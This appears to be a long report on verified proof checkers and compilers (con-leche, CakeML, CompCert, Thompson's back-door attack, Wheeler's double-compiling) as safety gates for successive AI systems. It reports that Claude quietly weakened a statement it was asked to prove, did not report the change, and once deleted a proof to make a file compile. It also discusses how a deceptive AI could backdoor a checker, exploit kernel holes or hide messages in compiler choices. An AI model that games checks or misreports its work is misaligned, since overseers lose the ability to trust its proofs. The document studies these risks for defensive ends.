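The theorem about con-leche concerns its source code in Lean. Lean's compiler translates that code for the machine, and Lean's runtime manages its memory and does its arithmetic. Neither has been proved correct, and a fault in the runtime caused one of the three ways to prove False that Lean's developers fixed in September.

Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and called the result con-ron. Using Aeneas, a tool for proving facts about Rust programs in Lean, Breitner obtained a proof that con-ron *refines* con-leche's checking algorithm, which means roughly that con-ron accepts a proof only if the algorithm would. This lets con-ron inherit con-leche's consistency theorem without needing its own model in set theory. Con-ron is also faster, taking a little under ten minutes of computing time to check Mathlib in the arena,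 compared with 17 for con-leche.

If a gate requires both programs to accept a proof, a fault in Lean's compiler alone can't get a false proof through. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the Rust compiler has the same bug, but an attacker could also use a different bug in each compiler, much as the Collatz proof exploited unrelated faults in two kernels. The attack is harder here because both checking algorithms have been proved correct. The attacker would have to find one file that makes the compiled versions of both programs depart from their source code in ways that lead both to accept a false proof.

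The two checkers are not independent in other respects, because they follow the same algorithm and decline the same nine tests. If the theorem about con-leche were mistaken, or people had misunderstood what it means, both could accept the same false proof. A fault in Aeneas could also lead people to believe the programs match when they do not.

### Can a faulty kernel certify its replacement?

The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. That kernel had accepted several proofs of False earlier in 2026, so it could have wrongly accepted this one too. How serious this risk is depends on how the proof was produced, and the Lean Language Reference's distinction between honest and malicious proofs helps in judging it.

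Suppose first that the author honestly tried to prove con-leche correct and made a mistake. A sound kernel would reject the proof. A faulty kernel would accept it only if one of the kernel's bugs happened to let the mistake through, and, as with Rocq, honest authors rarely trigger such bugs by accident. Even a kernel with several bugs can therefore provide good evidence about an honest proof. Harrison defended HOL Light's proof about itself in 2006 despite the same apparent circularity.

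But an AI that was trying to deceive people could write a checker with a back door and use a hole in the old kernel to "prove" that the checker is sound. People would then install a worse program than the old one and trust it more. There is no evidence that this happened with con-leche, but a gate for successor AIs must allow for it, because a system trying to get its descendants through would gain more from corrupting the checker than from forging any single proof.

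Having the new checker check its own proof doesn't protect against a dishonest author, who could have made sure that it accepts. It helps a little against honest mistakes. If a flaw in the old kernel made it miss an error in the proof, the new kernel may lack that flaw and reject the proof.

Rechecking with other kernels is more useful, because a fraudulent proof would have to get past all of them. The arena's tests include a 669-megabyte development named "con-leche", apparently its source code and proof. The official kernel accepted it in version 4.35.0, which included the repairs for all the holes found between July and September. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted it. Two rejected it, but both also reject many proofs known to be valid, and the other seven declined, crashed or ran out of time. Nanoda, which is written in a different language from the official kernel, took 84.5 seconds (Lean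 Kernel Arena, *Checker "nanoda"*), and Lean4lean took almost six minutes.

This is weaker evidence than 27 independent verdicts would be. The list includes several versions of the same program, including con-leche, con-ron and a variant of con-ron. Other checkers may have copied methods from one another, as lean4lean did from the official kernel. A capable AI could also have tested a forged proof against most of them in advance.

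Even so, replacing the old kernel gives a gate a large advantage. If every successor's proof goes to the old kernel, each new author gets another chance to find a hole in that kernel. If the gate uses con-leche, the old kernels have to be right about only one proof, which people can examine for months and run through checkers that did not exist when Claude wrote it. A later AI can't change that proof, so any holes in the old kernel that the proof did not exploit no longer matter. But if the proof is fraudulent, every generation that relies on con-leche inherits the fraud, so this proof deserves far more checking than any that come after it.

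Running more Lean kernels would not reveal a flaw in Lean's logic. If that logic were inconsistent, it would contain a valid proof that con-leche is sound, and every correct Lean kernel would accept it. Breitner hoped that a verified checker would also settle doubts about the logic. It can help, because the proof sets out a model in set theory that people can examine without relying on Lean. But a formal proof in Lean can't rule out an inconsistency in Lean's own logic. A proof of the same theorem in Isabelle or HOL4 would be better evidence that the logic is consistent, just as a proof in HOL4 was better evidence for Milawa's soundness than one in Milawa itself.

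People also have to read the theorem, because extra kernels can't check what it means. An AI that wanted to mislead people could weaken the formal definition of "accepted" or "model" while keeping the proof valid. These definitions are much shorter than the proof.

The table compares the verified checkers and lists what people still have to trust when they use each one. Every checker also depends on a working chip and on people understanding the theorem correctly.

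| Checker | Theorem proved | What checked the proof | What is still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milawa | Its machine code prints only true statements | HOL4 | HOL4, the operating system and the description of the processor |
| Candle | Every fact its machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic | HOL4 | HOL4, a large enough universe of sets, the operating system and the description of the processor |
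| MetaRocq | Its checker accepts exactly what the formal rules allow | Rocq | Rocq's kernel, the assumption that calculations finish, the guard checker and the compiler |
| lean4lean | Parts of the kernel follow Lean's theory; full proof unpublished in December 2026 | Lean | Lean's kernel, the set theory, the unproved parts, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
| con-leche | Every environment it accepts has a model in set theory | The official Lean kernel | That kernel's verdict on this proof, the set theory, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
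| con-ron | It follows con-leche's checking algorithm | Lean, with the help of Aeneas | The theorem about con-leche, Lean's verdict on the match, Aeneas, and Rust's compiler and runtime |

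## Verified compilers and compilers that compile themselves

Con-leche's theorem covers only its source code. In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed how far the machine code a compiler produces can differ from the source. He altered a compiler so that it inserted a back door into another program and copied the alteration into every later compiler it built, though neither appeared in any source code.

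*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) starts with a harmless example of the same kind of inheritance. Programmers write the C compiler in C and use each version to compile the next. In C, "\v" stands for the vertical tab character, and the compiler has to turn it into the number 11. The first time, a programmer must put the number 11 in the compiler's source. Once that version is running, the programmer can replace the number in the source with "\v", and the running compiler will fill in 11. From then on, each compiler passes the number to the next, although no source file contains it.

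Thompson changed the compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a back door, a second password that let Thompson log in as any user. Another change made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. After compiling this version once, Thompson could restore the clean source. Anyone who later used the installed compiler to recompile that source would get another compiler with the back door. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code.

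If a backdoored compiler like Thompson's translated con-leche, the theorem about con-leche's source code would still be true, but the program that people ran might accept a particular false proof. Every successor built with that compiler or its descendants could have a back door too.

### Compiling the same source twice

Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect this attack in 1998. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper first presented in 2005, worked out the details and gave the first public demonstration. Suppose A is the suspect compiler's machine code, S is its supposed source code and T is an unrelated compiler. The testers first confirm that A reproduces itself exactly when it compiles S. Then they do the following:

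1. Compile S with T. The result, B, has different bytes from A, because T translates programs in its own way. But if A really came from S, then A and B should behave identically.
2. Compile S again, this time with B.
3. Compare the output with A, bit for bit.

If A has no back door, A and B produce the same output when they compile S. A produces a copy of itself, so B must also produce a copy of A. If A has a back door, it can't add the back door to the output, because none of these three steps runs A. The output therefore lacks the back door and doesn't match A.

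The test works only if the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. T can have faults and even back doors, provided they don't alter the result in the same way as the back door in A. An attacker would therefore have to tamper with T as well. To make this less likely, Wheeler suggests using a T that is much older than A. A compiler from before AI systems could program would be a good choice for testing AI-built compilers, if people could show that their copy was that old.

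A second compiler used in this way gives better protection than a second proof checker. A checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so an attacker can combine unrelated faults in two checkers to make both accept a false proof, as happened with the false Collatz proof. Unrelated faults in two compilers would almost never produce bit-for-bit identical files.

Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), adds a formal proof that the test works under its stated assumptions. It also reports tests on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

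The test shows only that the source and the machine code match. If the source contains a mistake or an undisguised back door, so will the machine code. Wheeler also warns of "pop-up" attacks, in which someone adds the self-copying code to the source of version 2 and removes it from version 3. If version 2 compiled version 3, the back door can survive even though the sources of versions 1 and 3 are clean. People would therefore have to repeat the test for every generation in a chain of successors.

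### CompCert

Ordinary mistakes in compilers are far more common than back doors. CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, has a machine-checked proof that protects against many of these mistakes. It translates C into assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, the proof shows that the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the C program, provided that CompCert succeeds in compiling the program and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined.

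The first condition allows CompCert to reject a program, which is inconvenient but safe. Under the second, the theorem doesn't apply to a program with undefined behavior, such as reading past the end of an array. Anyone who wants to prove that a C program is safe must therefore also prove that it avoids such errors.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) provides evidence of how much the proof helps. The researchers' program, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, one version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater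 than 255.

Tests with Csmith, which generates random C programs, also found wrong-code bugs in CompCert, but only in parts that the proof did not cover. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could no longer find such bugs, after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence that the verified parts work for ordinary programs. It is weaker evidence about programs designed to exploit a fault, because Csmith's programs were random and left out some features of C, such as floating-point numbers and recursion.

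Later tests with Csmith found cases that CompCert's developers had overlooked when they added a larger integer type. According to a reply to Regehr in *Trust, But Verify*, the compiler just stopped with an internal error in these cases. That doesn't violate the theorem, which covers only successful compilations.

Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything outside the proof that could still make CompCert, or a version of it with extra optimisations, produce wrong code.

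| What people still trust | Its role | Faults reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq's kernel | Checks the proof | None that affected CompCert |
| Rocq's extraction tool and the OCaml compiler | Turn CompCert's Rocq code into a program | None that affected CompCert |
| Parts of the C front end, and the formal definition of C | Turn the text of a program into the mathematical object that the theorem is about | An array got three bytes instead of four |
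| Final expansion and printing of instructions | Turn the verified output into assembly text | Wrong code for copying memory on four kinds of processor |
| Assembler and linker | Turn assembly text into a file the computer can run | None |
| Descriptions of the processor and of how separately compiled code fits together | Define what the assembly code does | Wrong lists of the registers that some operations overwrite |
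| Memory allocator | Supplies memory, which the proof assumes never runs out | None |

Most of the faults were in the expansion and printing of instructions, a routine task that better tests could have checked. Researchers have paid more attention to the extraction tool, where Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no fault that made CompCert produce wrong code.

The faulty register lists are especially relevant to successors. A register is a small storage slot in the processor, and one register holds the address to return to when a function finishes. Some operations overwrote this register, although CompCert described them as leaving it unchanged. This did no harm, because CompCert saved the address elsewhere first. But some compilers save time by skipping that step in functions that call no others, where it is usually unnecessary. Someone could have added this optimisation to CompCert, proved it correct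 from the faulty description, and obtained a compiler that produced wrong code. A false assumption could likewise do no harm through many generations of successors until one of them found an improvement that relied on it.

CompCert also shows how to use a program without trusting it. Unverified OCaml code decides which values to keep in registers, and CompCert can check its decisions. An AI could make these decisions instead. But Rocq treats the outside code as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of a function that returns the number of times it has run. Rocq can prove that two identical calls return equal numbers, but in the running program they never do. Monniaux and Boulmé think CompCert is unlikely to run into this problem. An AI that samples its answers at random easily could. They describe a way to write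 the proof that allows identical calls to return different answers.

A proof about a C program and a proof about a compiler can be combined only if they agree on what C means. Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, gave this as a reason not to rely on CompCert. Heiser prefers to compile with GCC and then prove that the machine code it produced matches the source. This method, called translation validation, resembles proof-carrying code because neither method requires trusting the compiler.

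### CakeML and the bytes that run

CompCert's proof does not protect it from Thompson's attack. Its developers extract OCaml code from Rocq and compile it with the OCaml compiler, so a corrupted OCaml compiler could put a back door into CompCert. The developers of CakeML, the language that Candle runs on, avoid this risk by compiling their compiler inside the proof assistant HOL4.

Myreen (2021) explains the method in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*. The compiler is a mathematical function in HOL4 that takes a program and returns a list of bytes. HOL4 can evaluate this function for a particular program by proof, just as it would prove that 2 + 2 = 4, which produces a theorem stating exactly which bytes the program compiles to. The CakeML team had also proved that, for any program, the bytes the function returns behave as the program does, except that they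 may stop early if memory runs out. Together, the two theorems show that these bytes behave like this program. The combined theorem does not mention the compiler, so nobody has to trust a running copy of it.

The program can also be the compiler itself. A tool first turns the mathematical function into CakeML source code and proves that the two behave alike. HOL4 then applies the function to this source code, producing the machine code of a working compiler and a theorem that this code implements the function. CakeML was the first project to do this entirely inside a proof assistant. The compiler is also practical, since the programs it compiles run about as fast as those from other compilers for related languages.

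In Thompson's attack, an old compiler inserts a back door into the new one. CakeML's machine code doesn't come from an old compiler, and each byte of it appears in a theorem. If CakeML compiled a login program to accept an extra password, that would contradict the theorem, because the compiled program would behave differently from its source.

But HOL4 is a program that someone compiled in the usual way. A corrupted compiler could recognise HOL4's source and build a copy that accepts a false theorem about CakeML's bytes. People could guard against this with a version of Wheeler's test, by repeating the calculation in a copy of HOL4 built with an unrelated compiler and comparing the bytes. They would also need to confirm that the file they install contains the bytes in the theorem, because CakeML offers ready-made copies of the compiler for download and someone could alter one before it reaches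 the user.

*Self-compilation and self-verification* (Kumar, 2016) divides what people must still trust into three kinds: everything needed to run the machine code, the proof assistant and its logic, and the match between the theorem and what people take it to mean. The 2016 version of the compiler produced only raw machine code, so an unverified program had to package it into a file that an ordinary operating system could load. The theorem also relied on a mathematical description of the processor. The team later proved the correctness of a small processor they had designed, which extends the guarantee to that design.

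The exception for running out of memory matters more for some specifications than for others. A program that stops early won't break a rule against sending certain messages. But if the program's job is to shut down another machine within a second, stopping early could be disastrous. The CakeML team can now prove a limit on memory use for particular programs, which removes the exception for them.

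### A compiler that improves itself

The test case in Chlipala's essay *Safe recursive self improvement with verified compilers* is a compiler that would search through huge numbers of possible translations in parallel and compile itself repeatedly to become faster or use less memory. CompCert can't compile itself because it compiles C but isn't written in C, but CakeML already can.

An induction shows that such a compiler stays correct through any number of generations:

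1. People prove that the compiler's source code describes a correct compiler, one whose output always behaves like the program it translates.
2. Suppose the compiler in generation n is correct.
3. It compiles the compiler's source code, so the compiler in generation n + 1 behaves as that source code describes.
4. By step 1, the compiler in generation n + 1 is therefore correct.

If the first generation is correct, so are all the others. A single proof about the source code covers the whole chain.

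However, if the source code completely determines the compiler's output, the improvement stops at generation 2. Generations 1 and 2 both behave exactly as the source code describes, so when they compile it they produce identical files, which are generations 2 and 3. Wheeler's test relies on the same fact. Further improvement requires either new source code, which needs a new proof, or a compiler that can choose between translations. A faster compiler of that kind can examine more translations in the same time and may find a better one.

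Chlipala warns that such freedom is risky and gives the example of a company's email server. The specification requires the server to list all of an employee's messages but doesn't fix their order. The server could choose an order that depends on the boss's inbox, and an employee who knew the rule could learn the boss's secrets from a correct list. A compiler has much more freedom, because every program has many correct translations. A compiler that served several customers could reveal one customer's code through the choices it made when compiling another's. If a program had 1,000 places where either of two instructions would do, the compiler could hide a 1,000-bit message in them.

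Thompson's attack could still work within this freedom. Suppose the compiler's source code allows several correct choices at some point. A compiler could then build its successor to always make the choices that leak information, and to build its own successor in the same way. The source code would contain no trace of the attack, and every generation would still satisfy the theorem.

The other problem Chlipala raises is side channels, which leak information through effects that the specification leaves out. Even if the email server always gives the same answer, the time it takes may depend on the boss's inbox. Compilers can create such leaks. Suppose a program compares every character of a password before it replies, so that the delay is always the same. An optimised version might stop at the first wrong character. It would give the same answers, but an attacker could use the delay to guess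 the password one character at a time. This change would satisfy a theorem that covers only the answers, and a compiler that searched for faster code would tend to make it.

To address both problems, Chlipala suggests a menu of permitted behaviours, each fully determined and safe. The system can choose any item but must then stick to it, so that it "gets to surprise us exactly once". Chlipala and colleagues have used a similar idea to prove that compilers don't introduce timing leaks. They require each run of the compiler to settle on one behaviour, which may depend only on information that need not be secret. In a chain of successors, however, each generation could make a new choice from the menu. The menu would have to be safe for every sequence of choices, including choices one generation makes to influence the next.

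### What the induction passes on

The induction preserves whatever the theorem counts as behaviour. If the theorem covers only results, every generation will produce correct results but may differ from the last in speed, memory use, energy use or ability to keep secrets. The theorem has to cover these properties from the start for the induction to preserve them.

The induction also can't establish its own assumptions. Each new generation comes from running the previous one on a real machine, which must have enough memory and execute every instruction correctly. A message on the CakeML developers' mailing list, *Iterated bootstrap theorem?*, considers a theorem about a compiler that compiles itself several times in a row. Its writer thought such a theorem was probably within reach but would contain "weird nested assumptions" about each run. Having HOL4 do the compiling avoids these assumptions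 but is much slower than running the CakeML compiler directly. In the terms used earlier, the proof is a shared link in the chain and each run is a renewed link.

A mistake in the specification also passes to every generation, and a change to the specification needs a justification from outside the chain. ezyang's blog post *The new Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes this problem for F*, a language whose checker can verify its own source code. Its developers first proved the checker correct in Rocq, and that checker can then approve a new one that follows the same rules. But the proof that the rules are sound remains in Rocq. If the developers change the rules without revisiting that proof, the old checker may approve a new checker that correctly applies unsound rules.

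The biggest difference between this test case and a chain of AI systems is that a compiler should preserve behaviour, whereas a successor AI should do things its parent could not. If one program is safe, any program that behaves the same way is also safe, but a successor that behaves differently needs its own safety proof. Chlipala chose compilers partly because it is obvious what correctness means for them, which also makes them an easier case than the systems they are meant to represent.

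### Compiler proofs written by AI

New proofs about compilers used to take experts months, which would have slowed any chain that needed one per generation. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, February 2026) describes how Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, produced such a proof in five days. The proof is about a step in CertiCoq, which compiles programs written in Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. The step names every intermediate result, so (a + b) × (c + d) would become three instructions: x = a + b, y = c + d, and x × y.

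Human experts had already spent several months proving a related step correct, and Claude used their proof as a template. One of the paper's authors had earlier tried to write the new proof by hand but gave up because it was too complex and took too long.

| | Proof by human experts | Proof by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Several months | 90 hours over five days, including 63 hours of activity |
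| Length | 5,294 lines | 7,783 lines |
| Human input | Devised the method and wrote the proof | 114 prompts and two small manual corrections |

Many of the prompts told Claude only what to do next or to carry on, and it often worked alone for hours. But in a few difficult cases, Paraskevopoulou supplied the main mathematical idea. Claude had also made little progress when asked to complete the abandoned proof, and succeeded only after starting again from the template. In an earlier study of a verified file system, which Paraskevopoulou cites, language models proved only 38% of the sampled theorems. Having a closely related proof to follow probably helped Claude a lot, so the result is weaker evidence about proofs that need a new method.

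The theorem covers only programs that finish. The human experts had also shown that a program that runs forever still runs forever after translation. Their method requires the translated program to take at least as many steps as the original, but Claude found a counterexample in which three steps become two. It could not repair the argument, and Paraskevopoulou left that part for future work. The gap is small for CertiCoq, since Rocq normally accepts only functions that finish, but it would be serious in a compiler for control software, which is meant to run indefinitely.

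Claude had hidden this obstacle before anyone knew about it. It removed the requirement about the number of steps from the statement it was supposed to prove, used a zero to satisfy what was left, and did not report the change. Rocq accepted the result because the weaker statement was true. The change was discovered only when the final theorem required the missing part. On another occasion, Claude got a file to compile by deleting the proof it was meant to fix.

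A safety gate could prevent the first kind of change by fixing the final theorem in advance, as Philipp's system does with its specifications. Claude could then weaken intermediate statements safely, because the final proof would fail if they became too weak to support it. The gate would still depend on the proof checker. A month after this experiment, the same model found seven ways to make Rocq accept a proof of False. Nothing suggests that it used one here, but an AI able to write a successor's compiler proof may also be able to get an invalid one accepted.

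## Verified programs that still failed

A program can fail even when its proof is valid and the proof checker works, because the proof may cover less than people assume. Ten AI agents, working autonomously, wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean and proved it correct. One main theorem states that compressing up to a gigabyte of data and then decompressing the result returns the original data. The theorem is true, but testing soon made lean-zip crash.

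### A compression library with two faults

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the test, from April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation from a copy of lean-zip, so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then attacked the program, mainly by *fuzzing*, which means running it on huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran it almost 106 million times.

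No memory errors were found in the verified code. Claude, unaware of the proofs, called it "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". The proofs did not cover either of the two faults Claude did find.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which the agents had proved nothing about. An archive records the size of each file inside it, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program.

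The other fault was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 and uses the extra space for its own records. But 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero after 2^64 − 1, so if n is 2^64 − 1, the sum is 23 and the runtime reserves only about 23 bytes. A program that reads a longer file into that space overwrites whatever comes next in memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and a crafted 156-byte archive could trigger it through lean-zip.

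The theorem about recovering the original data would not have prevented either fault, even if it had covered the archive reader. It applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, and an attacker can write a file by hand. The theorem also does not show that the program compresses anything, since a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would satisfy it as long as the decompressor did the same. The agents did prove further facts about the compression format.

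Several Hacker News readers called the blog post's title misleading because it suggests that Lean had accepted a false proof. The blogger replied that the whole compiled program is a fair target, since people who lose their savings to a runtime fault won't care where the fault was. The critics are right that the test found nothing wrong with the proof, but a safety gate needs the blogger's standard because a successor runs as a whole program. The gate should at least require a list of every part that no theorem covers.

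### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

An older study, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), found the same pattern in larger programs. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on it even when some crash or the network loses messages. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to implement. The study examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs.

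The researchers read the code and specifications, and checked each system for bugs they had found in the others. They also ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced false error reports. In more than eight months, they found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, compared with 12 in one year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. The comparison is rough, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users, but it suggests that the proofs worked for the parts they covered.

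All 16 bugs they found were elsewhere.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
| Code and runtime connecting the verified program to the network, disk and memory | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |

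Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer made servers crash or hang. Some also allowed attacks. For example, Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but did not check for them in users' text, so a user could hide a second command inside the first. One crash happened in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function whose proof did not cover memory use. The function called itself once for each missing log entry and ran out of memory when one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

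The build-tool bug would be the most dangerous for a safety gate. IronFleet came with mismatched libraries that made its prover crash on startup. The verifier then printed an error count of zero and a warning that the prover had crashed. The build tool checked only the error count, so it would have reported any program as verified, including one that asserted a contradiction. The bug did not involve the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. The rule that a missing verdict counts as a rejection must therefore also cover crashes and unreadable answers.

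Fonseca and colleagues showed the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer discarded duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that they knew about the omission and did not consider duplicates part of the property they had set out to prove. Even so, a programmer who assumed the proof covered duplicates could have built a faulty application on the verified system.

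This experiment suggests that a useful way to test any specification is to break the program on purpose and check whether the proof still holds. If people could disable a successor's shutdown routine without invalidating its safety proof, the specification would not require shutdown. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that makes such changes automatically, but it chooses them at random. For one IronFleet function, it took about 8,000 attempts on average to find a change that verification missed.

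### A Lean function with two meanings

In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the proof exploits a function for extracting part of a text. Like many functions in Lean, it has a logical definition, which theorems are about, and a compiled version, which the computer runs.

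For one byte at an astronomically distant position, the logical definition gives an empty text, since nothing is there, but the compiled version returned the entire original text. Trail of Bits proved by ordinary evaluation that the extracted piece was empty, then used the compiled version to prove that the same piece contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction, so Fermat's Last Theorem followed.

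The second half of the proof used a command called native_decide, which runs compiled code and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom. The kernel accepts this axiom without repeating the calculation, as it would any other axiom a user declares, so the failure was not a kernel soundness bug like the one behind the false Collatz disproof. Lean's audit command lists the added axiom, and a gate can reject such proofs by allowing only Lean's three standard axioms. According to Lean's instructions for comparator, the user can supply a list of permitted axioms for this purpose.

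Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after it was reported, and removed the remaining disagreement five days later. But similar disagreements may exist in other functions.

The first arises when people accept proofs that use native_decide. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) presents a theorem that depends on 1,215 native_decide axioms. The theorem is probably true, since a disagreement between a function's two forms would affect it only if one of its calculations used that function on an input where they differ. But an author who wanted a false proof accepted would choose such an input. *count-catcher* (2026), a tool that also uses compiled calculations in Lean proofs, lists the unproved replacement of library functions with faster ones as part of its trusted base.

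People can avoid this risk even in large computations. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) describes a project that split its calculation into 3,204 pieces for the kernel to check. The project bans the much faster native_decide and enforces the ban with an automatic check.

The second situation is harder to detect. If a successor's code used the faulty function, someone could prove a true theorem about its logical definition without native_decide, and the audit would list only the standard axioms. An attacker could then supply the one input on which the running program departs from that definition. Banning extra axioms protects the proof but would not prevent this attack.

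### Statements that prove less than they seem to

Sometimes the proof, the checker and the compiler all work, but the theorem isn't the one people wanted. Karazoupis (2026) demonstrated this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with the Goldbach conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For even numbers n from 6 upwards, this means that there are odd primes p and q with p + q = n.

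Karazoupis replaced the equation p + q = n with a requirement that subtracting n from p + q leaves zero. The two are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 6 − 20 is 0. The new condition therefore holds whenever p + q is no larger than n, and the pair 3 and 3 satisfies it every time. The proof passed all six kernel checks in December 2026. This was the correct result because the doctored statement is true, but that statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture. In a separate check of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 gave the correct sum only for 6.

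Karazoupis ran the proof through comparator, which can't help if someone has doctored the trusted statement.

Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, gives even simpler examples. One file proves that 2 + 2 = 5 after redefining the plus sign to add an extra 1. Another proves it in a number system with only one number, so 2 + 2 and 5 are the same. Two kernels accepted both files and the audit command listed no unusual axioms, so only someone who read the definitions would notice the trick.

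Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, begins his tests for AI-written Lean code by asking whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. His example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that most readers would accept: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all zero.

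Buzzard's mistake makes the statement too strong, so any attempt to prove it will fail and someone will look for the reason. Karazoupis's makes the proof easier because the statement is too weak. Requiring a proof therefore filters out many statements that are mistakenly strong but lets the mistakenly weak ones through. An AI that keeps revising a statement until it can prove it will tend to drift toward weaker statements, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

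Such mismatches are common in AI-written Lean code. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts compared Lean versions of 20 research papers with the originals. Lean had accepted every proof, but the experts found 21 discrepancies. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) audited a project that seeks faster ways to multiply whole numbers. The project's website marked five of its ten parts as proved, but two of those covered only particular numerical cases of the general claim.

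Xena also reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved more than that, but readers who saw Lean code beside a paper could wrongly assume that it covered the main result.

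Buzzard next tests whether the code compiles, which can require a powerful machine. His own ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem. He declined to comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. People who want to check a successor's proof themselves may also need a more powerful machine than they have.

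### Formal proofs and the prose beside them

Mathematicians also disagree about what a formal proof shows about the written argument that comes with it. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof showing that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that their arguments differ in places. One step in OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the matching Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. In another step, the two use different methods and reach different bounds.

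Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but object that it doesn't show the paper's argument is correct. In a small experiment to illustrate this, they gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so the "translation" succeeded even though the original proof was wrong.

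Differences of this kind are normal. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) collects 4,076 of them and reports that AI models often waste millions of tokens on word-for-word translations that turn out to be impossible. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. Like the impossibility theorems about verifying AI, their argument concerns a method that must work in every case, so people can still compare a particular text with a particular proof.

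The dispute matters less for a safety gate than for mathematics. If the theorem is true and means what people think, the successor has the property it describes, even if the written explanation is poor. The explanation becomes a problem when people rely on it for something else. For instance, engineers might use a lemma from it to design the next generation, when the formal proof established only a weaker one.

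### When the AI also writes the specification

Fonseca and colleagues offer an explanation for finding no protocol bugs. A verified component can fail only if its developers make one mistake in the program and another in the specification or verifier that happens to hide the first. Two people working separately will rarely do this. But if one AI writes both the program and the specification, a single misunderstanding can produce matching mistakes in both.

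*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote security software and its specifications, and a human reviewed them. The verifier confirmed all 49,280 conditions it had to check. One program implemented SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. SSH creates each encryption key by combining four pieces of data in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them. No specification covered the order, so every proof succeeded. The opening exchange with another computer also succeeded, because it does not use these keys. The mistake appeared only when the program failed to decrypt the first encrypted message from OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program written by other people.

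Two copies of the agent's program would have made the same swap and communicated without error. The test worked because OpenSSH, an independent version of SSH, existed. No comparable independent version exists for a new kind of AI system, so people could not test a successor this way.

In another of Philipp's cases, an encoder for an encryption scheme always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs succeeded because they checked only for crashes and similar errors. The standard tests for the smallest version also passed, and only the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

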